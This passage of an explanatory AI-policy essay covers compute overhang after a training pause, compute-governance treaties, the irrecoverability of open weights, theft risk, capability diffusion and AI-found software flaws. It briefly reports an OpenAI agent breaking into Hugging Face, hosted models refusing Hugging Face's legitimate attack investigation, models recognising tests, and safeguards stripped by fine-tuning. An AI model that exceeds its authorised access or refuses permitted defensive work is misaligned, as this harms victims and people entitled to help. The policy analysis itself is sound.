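The first run after the pause can be 2.6 times as large as the last one before it. That is no larger than a run at that date would have been without the pause, because buyers would have acquired the same chips either way. But with the pause, developers go from 100 to 260 in one step, and nobody can study a model of size 161 first. After a three-year pause the step would be almost 18-fold, and after five years 119-fold.

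Full catch-up also removes most of the delay. A model that needs 150 units of compute arrives six months late, but one that needs 300 arrives on time. If growth only resumes its old rate, every later model arrives a year late. AI Impacts lists whether growth catches up as one of the questions the argument depends on.

The outcome would probably fall between these two cases. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies avoid huge leaps in spending because the returns are uncertain. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre alone needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A developer that had skipped the model of size 161 would have less evidence that one of size 260 was worth the money. But the supply of chips would not limit it, because even Grok 4's training run needed only a tiny fraction of the computation the world's chips can do in a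 year.

Better training methods would make the jump after a pause larger. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, the first run after a one-year pause would perform as well as an old-method run 7.4 times the size of the last one before the pause. Research would probably slow without large runs to learn from, but it would not stop. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes AI forecasts and policy plans, warns that companies could spend a pause preparing training data for later. This is one way the first model after a pause could be better than it would have been without one.

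### Would the chips still accumulate?

A pause might reduce developers' demand for chips. But according to Epoch AI, the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and they used part of that to serve customers. Even a slump in sales would leave an overhang, because installed compute can nearly double in the year after sales stop growing. A slump would matter more in a long pause, because the stock would fall further behind its old trend every year.

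Companies could use the new chips to serve customers during the pause. Fewer chips would sit idle, but a company can move them to training once the pause ends. Doing so would lose revenue and might break contracts, so strong customer demand slows the catch-up in training without removing the overhang.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* treats a chip shortage as strong evidence that a pause would not lead to a sharp jump. A reader objected that Nvidia could release three new generations of chips during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, so that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 30 percent more computing power each year, which is only 2.2 times as much after three years. Most of the growth in installed compute therefore has to come from making and buying more chips, which a shortage limits.

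### Is one large step worse than several small ones?

Developers and safety researchers learn from each model before anyone builds the next. In the example, the pause gives them longer with the model of size 100 but no experience with the one of size 161. The value of the pause for safety depends on whether researchers are shorter of time or of advanced models to test.

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for taking more time, because nobody knows how to make AI systems that reliably want what their designers intend, and building smarter ones as soon as possible does not teach anybody how. It adds that using all available hardware would not guarantee gradual change, because once a training run ends, the same chips can run many copies of the new model. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society longer to prepare.

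*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* concludes that there are none. This is weak evidence against jumps being common, because there are few comparable cases in which something holds a technology back while its main input keeps accumulating.

The worry is most serious for long pauses. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out "Plan A", a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the deal would hold back software while computing power grew about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, would have far more chips to run on. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the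 computing power makes such an explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

These figures assume that computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033. If it grew 2.6-fold a year instead, three years of growth would shorten the year to about seven weeks. A reader of the essay also objected that some research involves waiting. If an experiment takes a week, more chips will not make it faster. An explosion lasting less than a day therefore looks like an extreme case, but even seven weeks would leave governments little time to react.

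Plan A's remedy is for each country to put its data centres where the other could destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that either government would destroy the other's data centres, because both would lose their own. It leans towards starting instead by stopping the growth of computing power and letting software improve slowly. Governments can allow more chips later, but persuading them to destroy valuable data centres would be very hard.

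This alternative has its own risks, because better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought also thinks that gaining capability from more computing power is probably safer, since large models can reason in text that people can read.

### What each limit leaves growing

| Limit on | What it restrains | What can keep growing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Additions to installed compute | Better methods, and the share of existing chips used for training |
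| Chips held outside monitored sites | Computing power available for secret projects | Chips inside monitored sites, and better methods |
| Size of training runs | The largest new models | Chips, better methods and the number of smaller runs |
| Pace of research | Better methods | Chips |

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* mainly restricts how much computing power anyone may use to develop an AI system, although its title sounds like a limit on the world's chips.

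Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. The limit would slow the growth of installed compute but not stop it, and owners could still get more computing power from the same electricity by replacing old chips.

Stopping growth in the stock of AI chips takes a much deeper cut in production than it may seem. Suppose chips last exactly five years and governments had decided to hold the stock at its end-of-2025 level of 20 million H100-equivalents. In the long run, that allows production of 4 million a year, about as many as manufacturers sold in the last quarter of 2025 alone. But two-thirds of the 20 million were sold during 2025 and would last until 2030. With production at 4 million a year from the start of 2026, the stock would climb to about 30 million by the end of 2028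 and return to 20 million only at the end of 2030. Preventing that increase would require making almost no AI chips in 2026 and 2027.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a set number of operations. The proposal combines limits built into the chips, tracking of chips from factory to user, and legal measures such as export controls and production caps. For example, a cluster that exceeded its limit could shut down automatically.

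Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect secure controls on chips to take another two to five years to develop. If computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, the world would have nearly seven times as much after two years, all of it on chips without the new controls unless someone modified them.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold each year. At that rate, in just over four years a run of 10²² operations could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. Sixteen H100s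 could then finish in a week training that would now take them two years.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts revise the threshold regularly, using tests that show when a model matches earlier performance with less computing power. The treaty would also restrict the research itself, for which Scher and colleagues give three reasons. First, a threshold that keeps falling would eventually reach ordinary consumer computers. Second, progress can come in jumps too sudden for regulators to follow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed about sevenfold. Third, researchers might succeed with an alternative to deep learning, the approach behind today's models, that needs far less computing power.

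The AI Futures Project proposes a milder way to slow research inside US companies. Each company would have to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results it publishes. That would leave 5 percent for making models more capable. Regulators cannot easily tell safety research from other research. The publication requirement is meant to address this, because a company gains little from using the safety share to improve its models if its competitors can read the results.

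A limit set as a share of a company's chips gets looser as its stock grows. Under a 5 percent limit, a company that had used half of its chips to improve its models would have to cut that use to a tenth. If its stock then grew 2.6-fold a year, 5 percent would equal the original amount after 29 months. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure models' capabilities and adjust the percentages, which could correct for this. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* instead recommends a hard cap on the total computing power a company uses for research, and presents six-month training pauses and bans on new data centres as unattractive on their own.

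How long a country can slow down alone depends on its lead. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The AI Futures Project says about a year, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. A pause that short would create an overhang close to the 2.6-fold step in the example, much smaller than the 100-fold growth that Forethought fears.

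### Gathering existing chips under monitoring

Scher and colleagues argue that today's chips are worth finding even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Their treaty would give countries 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) and place it in a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners of smaller clusters could use their chips remotely after the move.

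At 2.6-fold annual growth, the world's stock would increase by 37 percent during those 120 days. The treaty therefore also requires monitoring of chip factories and halts AI chip production wherever monitoring is impossible. It controls the outflow too, by counting a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, so an owner cannot write chips off and keep them.

Smaller clusters of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Countries could declare their largest sites within ten days and progressively smaller ones later, though the delay would give them more time to hide the smaller sites.

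Plan A includes a similar search. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. If they missed 1.5 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the missing 300,000 could repeat Grok 4's training in about seven weeks. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5 percent would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is one reason Plan A aims to finish its work by about 2040.

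Monitored chips still exist, so the overhang remains. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that openly broke the agreement might be able to move quickly, whereas rebuilding could take a decade or more if everyone had dismantled their chips and factories. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a country must give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, and the treaty's governing bodies can use that time to make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. The notice requirement would not stop a government that expelled the inspectors and started training.

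## Released model weights cannot be recalled

A pause on training does not affect models that already exist. If one of them turns out to be dangerous, its developer can cut off every user within hours if it has kept the weights on its own servers. Once the developer has published the weights, it can take down its download page, but people who already have the file can keep using it.

### The stock of copies

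Releases, leaks and thefts all add copies of a model, and only the holders can remove them, because a developer cannot delete files from other people's computers. Suppose 100,000 people have each downloaded a copy of a model when its developer asks them to delete it, and 99 percent do so, leaving 1,000 copies. If each remaining holder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of uploading the model again, independently of the others, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will.

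Download figures describe the inflow, not the stock. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. One person may download the same model many times, and a company may download it once and copy it to hundreds of machines, so the figure doesn't show how many people have the model.

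According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts a model on its servers can monitor and limit its use, investigate abuse, cut off customers, update the safeguards or shut the model down. The developer loses all of these powers over any downloaded copy.

In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because that model's weights are public.

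A government can also order a host to cut off access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. About two weeks later the government relaxed the order and Anthropic restored access, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic thought the order unjustified, but both sides could reverse their decisions because the company still held the weights. Cutting off access does not undo what users have already done with a model, and they keep any text or code it produced.

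### What happened when developers tried to withdraw a model

Meta offered its LLaMA language model to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, for non-commercial use only. A week later, a user of the forum 4chan posted a link to the whole package on BitTorrent, which lets users pass files directly to one another. Others soon put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

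In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta about the leak of its LLaMA model. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) criticises the company's vetting as minimal. The senators warned that models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors" (quoted in MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release*). They were right that Meta could not get the copies back. But the case is weak evidence that the leak was dangerous, and Meta itself published the weights of later Llama models.

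Microsoft's case is closer to the situation that worries people, because the company found misuse after release. In late August 2025 it published VibeVoice, a text-to-speech system that can imitate a person's voice. On 5 September Microsoft announced that people had used it in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and that it had removed the text-to-speech code. The day before, someone had uploaded a full copy of the largest version to Hugging Face. Another user later made a further copy, *vibevoice-models*. According to its documentation, Microsoft had published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and share them, and that licence still applies. Microsoft therefore could not object, as Meta could, that people were breaking its licence terms by sharing the weights.

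Some developers make a takedown impossible from the start. A 2024 report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, describes how the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, so no single website could have withdrawn it.

Takedowns can still be useful. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Websites can remove such models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a significant barrier to casual users. Determined users can still find copies stored or uploaded elsewhere. A takedown may therefore reduce the number of users much more than the number of copies.

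### Copies, capable users and harm

The harm from open weights depends on how many people can use the model and what they do with it, as well as on how many copies exist. People debating open weights often use the number of copies as a measure of danger.

| | Goes up when | Goes down when |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | People download, leak, steal or duplicate the weights | Holders delete them |
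| Number of capable users | Holders get chips, skills or a version without safeguards | They lose access to chips |
| Harm per year | More users turn to misuse, or find better methods | Defences improve, or police catch offenders |

Harm per year is a flow. If it falls to zero, the damage already done remains, and so do the copies.

Many people who have a copy of a large model's weights lack the chips to run it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes 13 of them, which cost roughly $400,000 in 2025. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces the number of chips to seven but can reduce quality. An attacker can also rent chips instead of buying them, and some open-weight models are small enough for a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight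 Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

Skill is a weaker barrier, because one group can do the difficult work for everyone else. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese AI company Z.ai and the social enterprise Concordia AI, distinguishes four kinds of user: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the original developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues say that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

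### The argument for caution

The case for being slow to publish weights has three premises: copies persist after publication, developers may not discover harm until then, and developers who wait can still publish later.

The LLaMA and VibeVoice cases support the premise that copies persist. Old copies matter little in competition, because models lose value as better ones appear. A company that relied on the 2023 LLaMA today would be far behind its rivals. But if a model can guide somebody through making a biological weapon, it can still do so after a better model comes out. Its abilities may even grow, because users can add tools and further training. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that such improvements can take a model well beyond what its safety tests showed.

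There is also good evidence that harm can come to light late. OpenAI and Microsoft discovered problems only after release, and Tse and colleagues note that advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The main objection is that a new release adds little risk if people can already get an equivalent model. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b's knowledge of hazardous biology before releasing it. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Withholding gpt-oss-120b would therefore have kept little from an attacker.

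This objection is strong when the equivalent model is also open. If that model runs only on a company's servers, the company can still shut it down, so publishing a model of the same ability makes revocable access permanent. Small increases in risk also compound. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5 percent over the previous level, the risk ends up 63 percent higher, even though each release added little on its own.

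The last premise, that waiting keeps the choice open, holds because a developer can publish private weights later but cannot make public ones private again. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026), then published it later that year. Similarly, in 2026 Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 only after it had let selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings and then opened access through its servers.

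The value of waiting to release a model's weights depends on what the developer learns in the meantime. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, and three more months of testing would reveal 60 percent of such dangers. Waiting then prevents a harmful release in 3 percent of cases and delays the benefits of open weights by three months in the other 97 percent. With these invented numbers, waiting is worthwhile if the damage from a harmful release would exceed the value of about 100 months of benefits. If the tests would reveal only 6 percent of dangers, the damage would have to exceed the value of about 1,000 months of benefits. Offering the model through servers during the wait reduces the loss from delay, because many users still get most of the benefits.

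In July 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* describes how the company instead ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which also kept the attack data in-house. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus.

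Researchers benefit as well, since some safety research requires direct access to the weights. But anyone who discounts the risks of a release because similar models exist should discount its benefits for the same reason. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 only a month before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If an older open model could have done the same analysis, the new release added little to Hugging Face's defences.

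A developer that waits also cannot stop others from publishing. Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in the United States would probably not slow China, and would push users towards Chinese models. If another developer is about to publish an equally dangerous model, waiting protects the public only until that happens.

### How a small chance of theft accumulates

Waiting also keeps the choice open only as long as nobody steals the weights. If the chance of theft in any month is p, the chance of at least one theft is

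1 − (1 − p)^(number of months × number of holders)

The table's rate of 1 percent a month is an illustration, not an estimate. The holders could be several companies that each store a copy of the same model.

| Chance of at least one theft | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder, 1% a month | 11% | 30% | 45% |
| Five independent holders, 1% a month each | 45% | 84% | 95% |
| Five independent holders, 0.2% a month each | 11% | 30% | 45% |

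With five holders, each therefore needs to be about five times as secure to keep the model as safe as it would be with one. This calculation assumes that thefts from different holders are independent. But holders may use the same software, so a single flaw could expose all of them. If they were always robbed together or not at all, the chance of a theft over three years would stay at 30 percent. The true figure for five equally secure holders would probably fall between 30 and 84 percent.

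The monthly rate would also fall if security improved or if thieves lost interest as a model aged. If a stolen model matters only during its first year, the relevant chance of theft is 11 percent for one holder. However, a company that keeps training better models always has a model worth stealing.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a 1 percent monthly chance of theft for each holder. At that rate, five independent holders would still have a 16 percent chance of going three years without a theft, and some victims might not notice or report one.

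A reported leak of a model may not involve its weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how a group reportedly found the restricted model by guessing where it was. Using a model on a company's servers without permission is a security failure, but it does not give anyone the weights, and the company can block further access.

Theft also adds fewer capable users than an open release does, at least at first. A government that steals a model has good reasons to keep it to itself. If it publishes the weights or loses control of them, the result is the same as an open release, except that the developer has had no chance to prepare.

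### Acting before release and after it

| Measure | When it acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving hazardous material out of the training data | Before release | Users can supply the material later |
| Testing the model with its safeguards removed | Before release | Tests can miss dangers |
| Giving access in stages | Before release | Early users may leak the weights if they receive them |
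| Protecting the weights from theft | Before release | Some measures take years |
| Removing models from websites | After release | Private copies remain |
| Publishing a corrected version | After release | Users can keep the old one |
| Marking weights so that investigators can trace copies | After release | Users can remove the marks with some effort |

Measures that act before release can prevent a dangerous model from entering private hands. Filtering the training data goes further, because users cannot simply switch back on knowledge that a model never learned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning that knowledge as safeguards added after training did. However, Casper and colleagues report that researchers found one version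 of this method ineffective for gpt-oss.

Safeguards added after training are easier to undo. Tse and colleagues describe methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. These methods failed after others trained the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Testing a model only as its developer would release it can therefore make it look safer than it will be once others can modify it, so testers also have to try removing the safeguards.

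Staged access works best when early users do not receive the weights. Meta gave LLaMA's weights to approved researchers and lost control of them within about a week. Z.ai's partners evaluated GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before Z.ai published anything. The American developer Thinking Machines also favours staged access. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it calls release irreversible and says it tests its models thoroughly and supports defenders before opening access more widely.

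Protecting weights from the most capable thieves takes longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies could make some improvements quickly but would probably need years to secure their hardware supply chains and buildings. At the illustrative rate of 1 percent a month, a company that takes three years to finish that work has about a 30 percent chance of having its weights stolen in the meantime.

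After release, governments can still prosecute misuse, strengthen defences or limit access to the chips that large models need. Khawam argues that export controls applied at the right points can still help after the developer has lost control of the weights. These measures reduce how many people can use the weights or how much harm those people do, but they do not remove existing copies.

### Where governments stand

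The United States does not ban open weights. As of October 2026, it had no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models either, but it was restricting them in other ways, including bans on government purchases (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Lawfare quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying sanctions are "on the table".

The administration also runs a voluntary safety review of new models, which apparently excludes open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it should include them. If the review does exclude them, officials examine models that a company could still shut down but skip those that nobody can withdraw.

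Industry groups are urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models further. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, compares open weights with the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations backed the industry's appeal against broad restrictions. Anthropic, which keeps its leading models closed, also opposes blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). On 2 December 2026 the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries, as Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

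The European Union allows open release but asks more of those who develop the most capable models. Developers who sign its voluntary code of practice commit to testing open models that pose systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models against cyberattacks. According to Tse and colleagues, anyone who modifies a model enough to significantly change its abilities or risks becomes responsible for it as a provider.

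Britain's AI Security Institute takes a similar middle position. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research" and warns of their distinct risks.

In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for countries to encourage open source and for AI to remain secure and controllable. A national standards committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules and tell users which uses are prohibited. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

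## How AI capabilities spread and how fast defences follow

Withholding a model's weights delays others' access to its capabilities but rarely prevents it permanently, because other developers can train an equivalent model, and doing so gets cheaper every year. The number of actors with the capability therefore grows, and the harm from this diffusion depends partly on what defenders finish before attackers get the capability.

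### Two effects of cheaper computation

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat a model's performance as a function of the money spent on training it:

performance = A(H(investment))

H is how many computing operations a dollar buys, and A is how much performance those operations produce. Both improve over time as chips get cheaper and training methods get better. The cost of training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93 percent accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

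As costs fall, achieving a given level of performance takes less money, so more actors can do it (the access effect). The same budget also buys a better model, so the best-funded developers advance too (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the number of computing operations a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that the number needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halves every nine months. At these combined rates, the cost of a fixed capability falls tenfold about every 22 months. Suppose a capability costs $100 million at first, and each tenfold drop in cost lets ten times as many actors afford it.

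| Months since first appearance | Cost of the capability | Actors who can afford it | What $100 million now buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 5 | The original capability |
| 22 | $10 million | 50 | A model that would have cost $1 billion at the start |
| 43 | $1 million | 500 | A model that would have cost $10 billion |
| 65 | $100,000 | 5,000 | A model that would have cost $100 billion |

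The numbers of actors are invented, but they show how a capability can spread widely while the same few developers stay in front.

The example assumes that budgets stay constant, everyone shares the same methods, and actors use only models they trained themselves. In practice, the leaders' budgets have grown. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leading developers also publish less about their methods than they used to. Both changes widen their lead. Open releases speed up diffusion because anyone who downloads a model avoids the cost of training it.

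The lead also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s. Further spending brought almost no improvement, so others could catch up. Some dangerous capabilities may have ceilings too. If a model can already guide a novice through making a known pathogen, a better model may add little to the danger.

### How far behind other models are

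The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so how far open models trail closed ones also roughly indicates how far China trails the United States. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability, compared with its earlier estimate of three. In cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the leading open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar range from Britain's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a longer lag on those that keep their questions private.

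| What the estimate measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cyber capabilities (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Cyber capabilities (AI Security Institute) | 4–7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | 8–10 months |

Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Developers' choice of which results to publish may have the same effect. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its open model Kimi-K3 in July 2026, it published scores on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi-K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, ranked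 Kimi-K3 third on its index, behind both of those models.

A lag in months and a gap in capability measure different things. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that level. By then the best closed model scored 60, nine points higher. The 3.4-month lag does not predict when an open model will reach 60.

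The gap equals the lag multiplied by the speed of progress. Epoch AI reports a four-month lag and an average gap of 8 points on its index, which implies progress of 2 points a month.

| Speed of progress | Gap if the lag stays at 4 months | Lag if the gap stays at 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point a month | 4 points | 8 months |
| 2 points a month | 8 points | 4 months |
| 4 points a month | 16 points | 2 months |

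If AI progress doubles in speed and open models stay four months behind, their capability gap doubles. If the gap stays at 8 points instead, the lag halves to two months, and people may conclude that open models are catching up even though their capability gap hasn't changed.

People choosing a model today care about the gap, while people preparing for attacks care more about the lag. Faster progress makes the defender's job harder even when the lag is constant. By Little's law, if leading models gain three dangerous capabilities a year and each takes four months to spread, defenders are preparing for one at a time on average. If leading models gain twelve a year, the average rises to four.

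### What an adaptation buffer is worth

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability appears in leading models and when it becomes widely available. She was replying to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models.

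Toner's objection rests on the access effect. A policy aimed at the most advanced models can focus on the few developers with enormous computing clusters, but a policy against one fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, has to cover smaller and smaller computers. She says a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Nuclear weapons are easier to control because they depend on enriched uranium, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes as a physical bottleneck.

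The delay before attackers get a new capability protects people only if defenders use it. Suppose 1,000 water and power systems are vulnerable to a new kind of attack, and engineers can secure 50 a month. Attackers will get the capability six months after it first appears, but defenders need the first three months to recognise the danger and fund the work. Engineers can then secure only 150 systems in the time left, so 850 will still be vulnerable when attackers get the capability.

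| Change | Systems secured before attackers get the capability |
|---|---|
| None | 150 |
| Forecasters predict the capability, so work starts three months earlier | 300 |
| Wide availability comes three months later | 300 |
| Engineers work twice as fast | 300 |
| Nobody starts the work | 0, however long the buffer |

Toner recommends better forecasting and limited delays to open releases. She also suggests defensive measures, many of which do not involve AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how to recover from a major cyberattack. She offers these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that governments and companies should prepare society for advanced AI as well as trying to change what the models can do.

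Defenders can also use the leading models, for instance to find software flaws before attackers do. Pilz and colleagues caution that this works poorly where attack is much easier than defence. For example, a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin someone designed with a slightly worse model.

The buffer ends at different times for different attackers. At one byte per parameter, Kimi-K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill the memory of 35 H100s, so a government could run it on the day of release, while most individuals would have to rent chips or wait for a smaller model. There may also be no buffer at all because, as Toner notes, a new technique could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. She expects her approach to struggle if several threats arrive at once, and does not apply it to the danger that AI systems escape human control.

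### Finding software flaws faster than people fix them

Cybersecurity is an early test of whether defenders can use such a buffer. By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the flaws to people searching code with AI. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, attributes part of the longer-term growth to an increase in the number of organisations that may issue the official identifiers.

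These totals count discoveries of flaws that were already in the software. Only a repair removes a flaw, so the backlog of known flaws grows whenever people confirm flaws faster than they repair them.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for security flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, as of 2 November, the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the projects' maintainers, so about 4 percent of the combined total were marked as fixed.

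This figure is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report. By that count, maintainers have fixed about 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, leaving more than 4,400 unfixed.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic's total findings rose by 11,813 while the number marked fixed rose by 15. But most of the findings are unchecked candidates, and maintainers cannot fix flaws they have not heard about. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 candidates, had reviewed about 6,000 and lacked the staff to check the rest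 faster.

Reports therefore wait in two queues, one for checking and one for repair. Anthropic has shortened the first by sending nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them and who then do the checking themselves. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 such reports. They rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor flaws.

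More repairs do not necessarily shrink a backlog. In this invented example, repairs grow by a higher percentage than discoveries every year.

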